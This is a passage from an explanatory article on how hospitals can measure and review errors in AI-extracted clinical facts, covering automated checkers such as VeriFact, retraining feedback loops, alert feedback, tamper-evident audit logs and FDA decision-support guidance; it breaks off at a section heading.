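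Selective review uses the same uncertainty scores that active learning uses to choose sentences for labelling. Checking the least certain 10% of the facts takes about 280 hours. If 70% of the errors are among them, the reviewers see 14,000 errors. If the scores are no different for wrong facts than for right ones, they see 2,000, as they would in any random tenth. The mother's diabetes in the invented record might well be missed, because a rule-based program assigns a disease to the patient by default and records no uncertainty when it does. The hospital can test whether the scores are useful by checking 300 random facts from the uncertain tenth and 300 from the rest. If the uncertain tenth does contain 70% of the errors, the hospital would find about 42 errors in the first sample and 2 in the second.

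Automated checking covers every fact, but it raises false alarms. Suppose 20,000 of one million extracted facts are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong facts and 5% of the right ones. It flags 18,000 wrong facts and 49,000 right ones, so someone still has to review 67,000 flagged facts, of which only 27% are real errors.

| Method | Facts that people check | Hours | Errors they see | Errors left |
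|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000,000 | 2,778 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Random sample | 300 | 0.8 | 6 | 19,994 |
| Least certain 10%, errors spread evenly | 100,000 | 278 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Least certain 10%, with 70% of the errors | 100,000 | 278 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Automated checker, then review of its flags | 67,000 | 186 | 18,000 | 2,000 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they look at, but the physicians in the earlier experiments missed some. It also assumes that the hospital knows how good its checker is. The hospital can find out only by having people check a random sample that includes facts the checker approved.

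### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the 50,000 files come from 50 clinics of equal size. In one clinic, doctors list relatives' diseases without a heading, and the software gets 30% of that clinic's facts wrong, which makes 6,000 errors. The other 49 clinics have the remaining 14,000 errors, a rate of 1.4%. The hospital's average error rate is still 2%. A random sample of 300 facts would include about six from the bad clinic, two of them wrong, and the reviewer would have little reason to connect the two errors.

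If the reviewer instead checks 20 facts from each clinic, the work takes just under three hours. The bad clinic would have about six errors, while most of the others would have none. Samples this small can reveal a very high error rate but can't show that a clinic is safe, because 20 correct facts out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

The model in the blood-clot study by Wendelboe and colleagues did well overall but was wrong about most of the negative ventilation-perfusion scans. Errors can also cluster in patients with one disease. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a doctor whose LLM tool recorded slightly raised results on the PSA blood test as progression of prostate cancer, although small rises are part of normal variation. He caught the error in the first week, before it entered the chart, because he reviews all his notes after each visit. A reviewer who sampled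 from every department might have seen it once or not at all.

A developer can find some differences in how the software treats patient groups without labelling any notes. The developer runs the software on a note, adds a detail such as the patient's race or gender, and runs it again. If the detail is irrelevant to the question, the answer should stay the same. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to models that extracted facts such as housing and employment status. GPT-4 changed its answer more often than the researchers' own fine-tuned models did, according to Healthcare Dive's *Generative AI can identify social determinants of health data in notes*. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the test works on any model. It does not detect mistakes that the software makes for all patients.

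A hospital can't sample every combination of clinic, age, language and type of fact. Checking 20 facts from each of 1,000 combinations would take 56 hours. It makes more sense to start with groups where someone has reason to expect errors, such as a clinic with an unusual template, and with facts such as allergies, where an error is dangerous.

### How VeriFact checks a statement

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a program from Stanford that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the rest of the patient's record. The journal *NEJM AI* published the final version that December. The program works in three steps:

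1. It splits the summary into statements. These can be whole sentences or "atomic claims", which an LLM writes so that each makes a single point, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the results as facts.
2. For each statement, it searches the stored facts for similar meanings and shared words. Another model ranks the results, and the program keeps up to 50 of them, with the date and type of note for each.
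3. An LLM compares the statement with those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", with a reason. "Not supported" includes statements that the record contradicts or only partly supports, while "not addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter.

According to one summary, doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason, and it labelled the claim "not supported". It found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims.

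A coded fact such as "this patient has diabetes" is already a single claim, so it hardly needs to be split before it is checked. The way prose is split, however, affects the result. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that LLMs vary widely in how they divide clinical notes into facts, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports that some produce up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. If one model splits a summary with three errors into 30 claims, the error rate is 10%. If another splits it into 78 claims and only three are wrong, the rate is about 4%. Splitting can also create errors. VeriFact's LLM, given a sentence that listed several tests and several normal findings, produced the claim that a heart scan had shown no infection around the eyes.

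### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

To test the program, the Stanford team took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the database that Jeong and colleagues used for their simulated edits. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by an LLM. The final data set, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, contains 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label was kept. If all three disagreed, two more clinicians labelled it, and a further clinician helped to settle any remaining disagreement. In all, 27 clinicians took part.

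Labelling the slightly larger preprint version took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, checking the invented hospital's million facts would take about 40,000 hours instead of 2,800. The clinicians had to search a patient's whole record, so 10 seconds per fact is realistic only if the software shows the reviewer the passage each fact came from.

The preprint gives these results for the LLM's summaries. The last column is a rough estimate of how often a single clinician would match the gold standard.

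| Unit | Agreement among clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the gold standard | One clinician's, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 94% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92% |

HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% as the published version's best result and compares it with the 88.5% among clinicians. Chung and colleagues made a similar comparison in the preprint, and suggested that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. But the preprint's 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. The comparison also favours the program because two individual clinicians can each make mistakes, while a majority vote removes many of them. If a clinician is right with probability a, and there are two possible labels and independent mistakes, two clinicians agree with probability

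a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 0.885 when a is about 0.94. On that estimate, VeriFact does about as well as one clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims. It is still useful because it can work through an archive that no clinician has time to read.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker finds rare errors. In the invented archive, where 98% of the facts are right, a checker that approved everything would agree with the truth 98% of the time. One with 93.2% agreement would be wrong about 68,000 facts, more than three times the number of errors in the archive. A hospital therefore needs to know both what share of errors the checker catches and how many correct facts it flags.

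The gold standard is also least reliable for the errors. When at least one clinician labelled an atomic claim from an LLM's summary "not supported", agreement was only 34%. Selecting claims this way almost guarantees a low figure, because in a two-to-one vote only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, or 33%. But the low figure also means that all three clinicians rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported. In a hospital, too, reviewers may disagree about a flagged fact.

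VeriFact did worse on summaries clinicians wrote. Its agreement on atomic claims was 79.2%, even with the two negative labels merged. The clinicians knew things that were not in the database, and Chung and colleagues expect the same difficulty when a clinician edits an LLM's draft. The program could flag a true addition, such as a blood culture result the physician learned from a colleague, because nobody had recorded it elsewhere.

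VeriFact checks only what is in the text, so it can't detect omissions. It also treats everything in the record as true. If a physician deletes the false diabetes diagnosis from the problem list but an old discharge letter still contains it, the extraction software may extract it again and VeriFact may find support for it.

### When the checker repeats the extractor's mistake

An automated checker is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the extractor's. In the earlier example, the checker caught 18,000 of the 20,000 errors. If it misread the notes in the same way as the extractor for half of the 20,000, and caught 90% of the rest, it would catch 9,000 errors and miss 11,000. A hospital that still assumed the checker caught 90% of all errors would conclude that only 1,000 remained.

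In the VeriFact preprint, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. If it misread a record the same way when writing and judging a claim, its agreement with the clinicians who labelled the same summaries would fall, so the reported scores already reflect such errors for that model. A hospital without clinician labels would not detect these errors.

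The way VeriFact stores facts could also hide a mistake from the judge. If the LLM splits "Mother died at 74. Diabetes, stroke." and stores "The patient has diabetes," the judge receives a clear statement supporting the false diagnosis. The line about the mother may not be among the retrieved facts. Giving the judge the original passage and the sentences around it would help, but it would also give the judge more text to process.

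Using a different model as the checker should help too, but two models may still misread the same ambiguous abbreviation. Chung and colleagues' final data set includes verdicts from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so developers can test how often different judges make errors on the same statements.

### Social needs at San Francisco General

Some direct evidence of a checker being too lenient comes from Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. Its 23 inpatient social workers spend more than 300 hours a week reading records to identify patients' needs, such as housing, food and safety. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which GPT-4o extracts 15 kinds of information with supporting quotations.

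While revising the prompts, the team also had GPT-4o judge the extractions, using 1,216 notes from 99 patients. GPT-4o's agreement with the prototype rose from 0.77 to 0.95. Four project members, a mix of data scientists and people with clinical experience, then labelled 85 other notes by hand.

| Information | GPT-4o judge and prototype | Annotators and prototype | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
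| Patient's contacts | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Reason for social work consultation | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Food insecurity | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The judge gave high scores to the two kinds of information on which the prototype did worst. The notes were different and the annotators did not fully agree, so a shared misreading is only one possible explanation. The definitions may have been unclear, and two runs of the same model may have interpreted them alike. In either case, the judge's scores would not have alerted the team to a problem. The 0.65 is also not apparent from the overall figure of 0.89.

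Kothari and colleagues chose the 85 notes so that rare needs would be in the sample. An LLM first estimated the probability that each need appeared in each note, and the chance of selecting the note for that need was

chance of selection = max(minimum, estimated probability)

With a minimum selection probability of 0.05, a note with an estimated probability of 0.6 for immigration problems has a 60% chance of selection, and a note with an estimate of zero still has a 5% chance. The minimum matters because the software's omissions would be in notes where the LLM detects no problem. A hospital-wide average calculated from this sample has to give more weight to notes with a 5% chance, since each represents about 20 like it.

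Even so, Kothari and colleagues aimed for each kind of information to appear only about five times or more. If food insecurity appeared in 5 of the 85 notes, software that never reported it would agree with the annotators on the other 80, or 94%, so the prototype's 0.95 might mean very little. Recall would be more informative. They planned their sample size around it, but their main results give agreement instead.

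The social workers had no time to label the test notes. They could meet the developers for one hour every few weeks, and the team used that time for definitions and difficult cases. To help the social workers check the output as they worked, the prototype was designed to show a green mark beside information the team had tested and an orange mark beside information that needed checking. Both of the weak categories had been tested, so such marks should also depend on the test results.

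Raths (2026) reports in *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* that the hospital's system covered 22 areas of need by December 2026. Social workers now review the AI's assessments and suggested services before any recommendation reaches a patient. The prototype's accuracy figures may not apply to this larger system. If the hospital records the changes social workers make, it could use them to calculate newer figures, but these would not count errors the social workers overlook.

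### Mount Sinai's check of 671 summaries

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, used an automated checker on a much larger scale to evaluate Epic's IP Insights, a tool inside the EHR that summarises a patient's notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of their preprint. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers developed an LLM-based detector on 30 of the summaries, tested it against physicians' judgement on 5, and ran it on the other 671.

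The detector split those 671 summaries into 40,452 units of content and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science describes all of these as fabricated, but the number depends on the detector being right. In the test, it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, disagreeing on nine. If it disagreed equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or about 14.8% if every one was a missed error. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the test units came from only five summaries, which may not represent the other 671.

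Yesil Science gives no rate for missed content. The closest figure it gives is the share of available notes the tool used, which averaged 5.8%. Hospital notes repeat one another and many are irrelevant to a summary, so this figure doesn't show how many important facts the tool missed. To measure omissions, clinicians would have to list what each summary should contain, which is slower than checking the facts already in it.

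The summaries also changed between runs. When the tool generated each summary twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. A physician may therefore see a different summary from the one the researchers checked, and a single test before launch doesn't guarantee its accuracy. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes continuous checks while a tool is in use. Facts that appear in only one version would be sensible candidates for human review.

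A smaller study at Stanford suggests that a detector of invented content would miss a more common problem, omitted information. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a 10-week pilot in which 11 hospital physicians used AI-drafted summaries. Missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%), according to epocrates, a medical reference service. These percentages aren't comparable with Mount Sinai's, because a missing fact can't be counted as a unit of the summary. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, so a checker that read only the same notes at the same time would have missed them too.

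## Retraining on records the software has influenced

Errors that reviewers and automated checkers miss stay in the patients' records, and the hospital may later use those records to retrain the software. Suppose the software extracts 10,000 facts, of which 1,000 are wrong. Physicians correct 600 and miss the other 400. The database stores those 400 as accepted, along with the 9,000 correct facts. If the developers assume that every fact the physicians left unchanged is correct, 400 of their 10,000 training labels are wrong, or 4%.

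If those 400 were random mistakes, the correct labels would probably outweigh them. But each one repeats a mistake the model already makes, and physicians catch some kinds of error far more often than others, as the trial in the children's emergency department found. Suppose half of the 1,000 errors are invented statements and half are misread abbreviations:

| Kind of error | Wrong facts | Corrected | Stored as right |
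|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Misread abbreviation | 500 | 150 | 350 |

Nine in ten of the labels for invented statements are corrections, but seven in ten of those for abbreviations confirm the misreading. A model retrained to follow the majority for each type of error will stop inventing statements but keep misreading abbreviations. It now extracts 9,500 facts with 500 errors, which raises its precision from 90% to 94.7%. If physicians again correct only 150 of the errors, the hospital will calculate a precision of 98.4% from its own records.

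Retraining has helped, but repeating it won't remove the remaining errors, because each round adds another 350 labels in their favour.

Missed facts can do more damage. If the software missed 3,000 facts in the same notes, developers who assume that unmarked text contains no facts add 3,000 wrong labels to the 400.

### When a wrong prediction becomes the label

The errors in this example persist but do not multiply. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a case in which errors do multiply. They used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and models that use measurements such as heart rate and blood tests to predict whether a patient will die. About 10% of the patients died.

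In the simulation, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then makes the prediction look correct. Each update has three steps:

1. The model predicts the outcomes of a new batch of patients.
2. Where it wrongly predicts death, the simulation changes the recorded outcome to death, with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model.
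3. The model learns from the altered records. The simulation then resets the risk score above which the model predicts death, so that the false positive rate (the share of survivors it expects to die) appears to be 20%.

With full trust, even the first batch is badly distorted. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would have survived, but with a false positive rate of 20%, 180 of them are recorded as deaths, in addition to the 100 real ones. So 18% of the labels are wrong, compared with 4% in the extraction example.

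On unaltered records, the false positive rate kept rising as the updates accumulated. In a test with a simple model, the AUC, which is the chance that a patient who dies gets a higher risk score than one who survives, stayed stable. If everyone's score rises together, the AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order, but more survivors score above the threshold for predicting death. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

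Updating normally helps a model keep up with changes in patients and treatment. Without the feedback, a model updated yearly did better than one trained only on the first two years of data, but the feedback reversed that result.

The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch, and least when updates also included the original training data. This matters for tools that learn during review, such as IDEAL-X. It keeps its old counts, which should help, but it starts with no labelled reports, so it has no equivalent of the original training data.

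The rise was also slower when the simulated clinicians trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues tried fixed levels of trust from 50% to 90%, and a version in which trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. That version worked for one type of model but not for another, which still looked accurate on the original records, so the clinicians kept trusting it.

The best practical remedy was to leave out every new case in which the model had predicted death. This worked almost as well as removing just the incorrect labels, which a real hospital couldn't identify. Dropping a random selection of the recorded deaths worked nearly as well, and better than dropping the cases where the model's predictions were least certain.

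### Finding the wrong labels afterwards

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used the Boston data again in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which doctors act on every prediction, but also tested what happens when people correct some of the errors. When people corrected a random half of its errors, a model with a 20% false positive rate deteriorated less than an uncorrected model with a 10% rate.

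Both models began with about the same number of wrong labels. Random corrections fix errors of every kind, while a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones. This is encouraging for physicians' corrections, but the result may not fully apply to them because physicians don't correct errors at random.

When the initial false positive rate was 20%, larger neural networks deteriorated more than simple models because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard techniques that discourage this slowed the decline substantially. LLMs may be vulnerable too, since they are much larger than any network in the study, but the study did not include one.

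Adam and colleagues also tried to find the wrong labels with three methods, using data on incomes and credit risk. On the income data, all three found random errors better than chance. The model's own errors were harder to find because a label that agrees with the model's prediction does not stand out, and on the credit data none of the methods beat chance.

Leaving out the positive predictions was again the best method on the hospital data. The next best method gave more weight to examples that improved the model's results on a clean set of records, but it did worse than ordinary retraining when there was no feedback problem.

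### When a correct prediction spoils the data

A model's correct predictions can also make its future training data misleading. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die, and doctors act on the prediction and save the patient. The record now links dangerous test results with survival, so a retrained model may underestimate the danger. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using data from 130,000 patients in New York and Boston.

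In a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, researchers varied how often doctors acted on the models' warnings and how often this prevented the outcome. They set each model to catch 90% of the cases it was meant to predict. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. Specificity here is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly clears.

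| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| The hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The largest loss matches a result in the preprint, where specificity fell from an unusually low starting point of 0.44 to 0.27, although only 5% of the correct warnings had saved a patient. The average drop over all rounds of retraining was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48, but it still raised the number of false alarms from 40 to 52 per 100 survivors.

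Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model a record of which patients' doctors had acted on a warning, and also tried leaving those patients out of the data. Neither method fully restored the lost specificity.

Data from a working hospital system suggest a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which predicts when patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. They followed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert changed the outcome, then simulated retraining. Each round lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. Leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate seemed to help.

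### Does this apply to extraction?

All of these studies concern models that predict what will happen to a patient, so applying their findings to extraction is an inference. The effect that Vaid and colleagues describe probably doesn't carry over, because extraction software reports what a note already contains, and treatment can't change that. Vaid and colleagues similarly consider diagnostic models immune to the effect because treatment can't change a past diagnosis.

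The simulations by Adam and colleagues are a better match, because an uncorrected false diagnosis becomes a training label just as a wrongly predicted death does. But extraction errors are easier to correct, because anyone can reread the note about the mother's diabetes, while nobody can find out whether treatment would have worked for a patient who has died.

### Machine-written notes as training data

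Software also influences the notes themselves. DAX Copilot, an AI scribe, was trained on over 10 million encounters, according to its product page as cited in *The new narrative medicine*. As more clinics use AI scribes, more of the notes available for training will have begun as machine drafts.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme case of this retraining. They fine-tuned a language model on real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the machine-written reports alone, and repeated the process for four generations. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample they checked.

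That model was GPT-2, which is small and dates from 2019. When the test was repeated on eye-clinic notes with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the model gained vocabulary rather than losing it. Many of the added words were irrelevant, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

For GPT-2, they also tried keeping some human-written reports in each round. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It was about 5.4 at the start.

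| Share of human-written reports | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.19 |
| 50% | 6.81 |
| 75% | 6.21 |

Even 25% human-written reports prevented most of the loss. Training on up to five times as much machine-written text, with no human-written reports, made the loss worse (346.6). The variety of the model's own writing recovered much less. With 25% human-written reports and a filter that chose the most realistic machine-written ones, the model used 93 different words, down from 6,025 at the start.

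Nobody corrected the reports between generations, so the experiment shows what happens without review. The test by He and colleagues does not establish their claim that human review can't be relied on to stop the damage. The two physicians who edited summaries from the last two generations rewrote 87.6% of the text, so they had clearly noticed the problem.

A reviewer would find it harder to notice a plausible diagnosis that doesn't belong. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had an LLM add such a diagnosis to a note in a patient's record as an unconfirmed possibility, then had other LLMs summarise the hospital stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 2.5% to 31.2% of the summaries, depending on the model and type of diagnosis. Nearly all of these still listed it as a possibility, and the summaries' overall quality scores did not detectably change.

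A clinician reviewed 24 of the additions and judged 14 to be truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and five of those would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

Liu and colleagues also padded the records with extra text. Copied human notes made little difference, while AI-written summaries of earlier notes made the final summaries slightly worse. However, an earlier study they cite found that repetitive human-written notes reduced the accuracy of trained models.

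This experiment tested how models read a record, without retraining any of them on the results. The experiment by He and colleagues involved retraining, but on text that no physician had corrected. Neither experiment can show how much harm uncorrected errors do when a hospital retrains its extraction software.

### Protecting the training labels

A hospital can start by recording whether anyone reviewed each fact. Suppose physicians opened the source text for 6,000 of the 10,000 facts in the first example, corrected 600 errors, and missed 60. If the developers train only on those 6,000 facts, the share of wrong labels falls from 4% to 1%.

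The retraining data should include the facts that physicians checked and accepted. A model trained only on the 600 corrections would have no examples of its correct extractions and might stop extracting true facts. Leaving out all positive predictions, the remedy that worked best in the simulations, has a similar weakness for extraction because it would discard every fact the software got right. It would be safe only if the original training data contained enough correct examples.

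Opening the source text doesn't prove that a physician read it carefully. In 2022, Adam and colleagues suggested recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see a prediction, using a random sample of patients to avoid disrupting the clinicians' work. For extraction, a physician could list the diagnoses in a note before seeing the software's suggestions. The list would also reveal diagnoses the software had missed.

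Marking machine-written text would let developers leave it out of training. He et al. call for permanent tags on such text and a minimum share of human-written records in the training data. *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026), a theoretical article without data, proposes that record systems add tamper-evident marks automatically and that hospitals store human-written records separately. Shih acknowledges that this approach would be expensive to add to old systems, would leave less data for training, and could lead physicians to verify records only as a formality.

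A single label for a whole note is too crude for retraining, because a signed note may mix unchanged machine text with corrections and the physician's own additions. If the system labeled each sentence, developers could train on a corrected drug dose and leave out the paragraphs that nobody had changed. They would still have to remove edits that the source material doesn't support.

To tell whether retraining has worked, the hospital needs a gold standard that people have labelled without seeing the software's output, because logs and marks cannot show this. In the abbreviations example, measuring against it would have given the true precision of 94.7% instead of 98.4%.

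*Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, an article on computer models of individual patients, recommends keeping a fixed set of real examples out of training. A fixed set lets staff compare successive versions of the software, but it gradually stops resembling the hospital's current notes, so staff also need to label new notes.

Developers can also give more weight to labels from reliable reviewers. If e is the share of facts that are wrong before review, d is the share of errors a reviewer catches, and the reviewer never rejects a correct fact, then

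P(wrong | accepted) = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If the software gets 10% of facts wrong (e = 0.10), a fact accepted by a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 1.1% chance of being wrong. For a reviewer who catches 30%, the chance is 7.2%. The kind of fact can matter more than the reviewer. If the software misreads a certain abbreviation half the time, a reading accepted by a reviewer who catches 30% of those errors has a 41% chance of being wrong. Developers should give such a label very little weight, regardless of who accepted it.

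To estimate e and d, the hospital needs facts whose correct values it already knows, because the correction log doesn't show whether an uncorrected fact was right or was an error the physician missed.

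## Who reviews feedback and approves changes

Someone has to decide which corrections should change the software, because a changed filter, prompt or model affects every later patient. Hospitals have more experience making this decision for alerts than for extraction. Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center put feedback links inside their decision-support alerts and counted the responses from January 2019 to June 2022.

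### Feedback on alerts at two US organisations

Each alert showed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opened a page where the clinician could type a comment, and the software recorded the alert and the patient's visit. Comments reached the decision-support team by email immediately. The teams also received one email the next day with the remarks that clinicians typed when they overrode an alert. The figures cover rule-based alerts other than medication warnings.

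| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Times an alert appeared | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Comments through the feedback links | 2,033 | 606 |
| Comments typed when overriding an alert | 393,444 | 229,826 |

Clinicians left one comment through the links for about every 18,000 alerts. Override comments were far more common, but many only explained a clinical decision, such as "Patient discharging today".

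At Mass General Brigham, two physicians, four application coordinators and two data scientists reviewed the feedback. They spent about an hour each working day on override comments and up to half an hour more investigating individual cases. Roughly 450 override comments arrived per working day, so if the team read them all, each got about eight seconds. At Vanderbilt, two informaticians reviewed the feedback with help from other specialists. Both teams investigated every comment left through the links and tried to tell its writer what they had found and planned to do.

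Two-thirds of the ratings at Mass General Brigham had no comment, and the team did not investigate them because a frowning face alone does not show what went wrong. Clicks on MiADE's suggestions did not show this either.

Neither organisation reported how many alerts it changed, but they described four cases. In one, a clinician overrode a warning that a heart patient had not received a beta blocker before surgery, commenting that the patient had. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from the software's list of beta blockers. Adding it cut the number of warnings by 97%. In another, clinicians kept complaining that patients flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did not have it. The team decided the main problem was that the alerts lacked an explanation, and rewrote them to show the relevant risk factors and test results. The alerts appeared as often as before,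 but clinicians seemed happier with them. Software that learned directly from the complaints would have treated each one as evidence that the patient was not septic.

The third case concerned an alert about assigning patients to a team, which made no sense at a small hospital without such teams. The informatics staff discussed it with the hospital's leaders and switched it off only there.

The fourth began when a staff member changed an alert about a type of antidepressant to appear for every adult, so that it would be easier to screenshot, and the change accidentally went live. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient visits.

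These cases concern alerts, and only some of their lessons apply to extraction. A hospital that collects corrections to extracted data also needs staff to read them, a way to ask the physician what was wrong, and someone with the authority to make a local exception. But missing information is harder to notice than an alert that appears for every adult. If an update had stopped extraction software from finding the antidepressant in patients' notes, the warnings would have stopped, and nobody would have had an alert to report. Feedback can quickly reveal a bad change that produces unwanted output, but the hospital has to test before release to catch one that hides facts.

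Feedback kept within one hospital also does not warn other hospitals that use the same product. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

### A log that shows tampering

After a patient is harmed, people may disagree about what the software suggested and what the doctor changed. Kieseberg, Malle, Holzinger and colleagues (2016), in *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop*, proposed a log to settle such disputes. They wanted to protect doctors from blame for a system's bad advice and to stop doctors from covering up their own mistakes.

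The log gives each change to the database a code, called a witness, that depends on all the changes before it:

wᵢ = H(wᵢ₋₁ ‖ Dᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ Mᵢ ‖ rᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the change, Mᵢ is the user who made it, tᵢ is the time, rᵢ is a secret random number, and wᵢ₋₁ is the previous witness. The symbol ‖ joins these items end to end. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Different texts give different codes in practice, and nobody can recover the text from its code.

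Suppose the log for the woman in the invented example has three entries: the software suggests diabetes, a doctor accepts it, and a second doctor deletes it a few weeks later. If the first doctor then changes the second entry to "rejected", the second entry's witness no longer matches. The third entry's witness depends on the second's, so it no longer matches either.

Without the random numbers, a database administrator could alter an entry and then recalculate all the later witnesses. To prevent this, an independent organisation chooses the secret starting value used to generate the random numbers. To check the log, that organisation starts from a backup it trusts, repeats every logged change, and recalculates the witnesses. The first mismatch shows where someone altered the log. The organisation also compares the resulting database with the live one to find changes made directly to the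 files.

The method requires access to the database's internals, which commercial suppliers often keep closed. For those systems, Kieseberg and colleagues suggest adding the witnesses to the data stream that a database sends to its backup copy. The independent organisation must then run a full copy of the database, which requires licences and trained staff.

Someone with complete control of the server can still defeat the log, for instance by recording the random numbers as the computer generates them. A person who can edit the files could also insert false data and remove it just before a check, so the checks should come at random times. A more ordinary weakness is that the same hospital may employ the doctor, run the database and check the log. Kieseberg and colleagues recommend that an outside organisation check it. They had not yet built a prototype, so they had no evidence of how the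 log would work in a hospital.

They also assume that every entry was correct when the doctor made it. If a doctor accepted the mother's diabetes as the patient's diagnosis, the entry would still have a valid witness. The log can prove that a doctor accepted the diagnosis at 10:14, but not that the doctor read it first or that the patient had diabetes. The log also covers only what reaches the database. If an LLM runs on another computer, the hospital has to write the model's version and prompt into the database with each suggestion, or the log will not show which software gave the advice.

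An ordinary version log would be enough for everyday maintenance, such as finding which batch of corrections made a model worse. The protection against tampering matters mainly when someone has a reason to lie.

### Which decision support US regulators cover

In the United States, whether a regulator has to review a change depends first on whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, issued its current guidance on this question on 29 January 2026. By law, decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions:

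1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a discharge summary.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, for example with a list of options, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

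The guidance's examples include a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test, based on the recorded diagnosis. The reminder about the woman's eye check is very similar, so it would probably not be a device if it showed the physician its basis. Drug allergy warnings can also be non-devices. A sepsis alert is a device, partly because a doctor has too little time to review the reasons for it.

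The same extraction software could supply facts to all three. The guidance includes no example of a program that only turns notes into codes, so the status of such a program is unclear. The program makes no recommendation itself, but a company that sells it as part of a sepsis alert should probably treat it as part of the device.

The fourth condition concerns what the software allows a physician to check, but physicians often miss errors even when they can check for them. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It recommends that the software show the information it used and flag missing or unexpected data. For the eye-check reminder, this could mean displaying the diabetes diagnosis. The physician would be more likely to spot the mistake if the screen also showed the line about the patient's mother.

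### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

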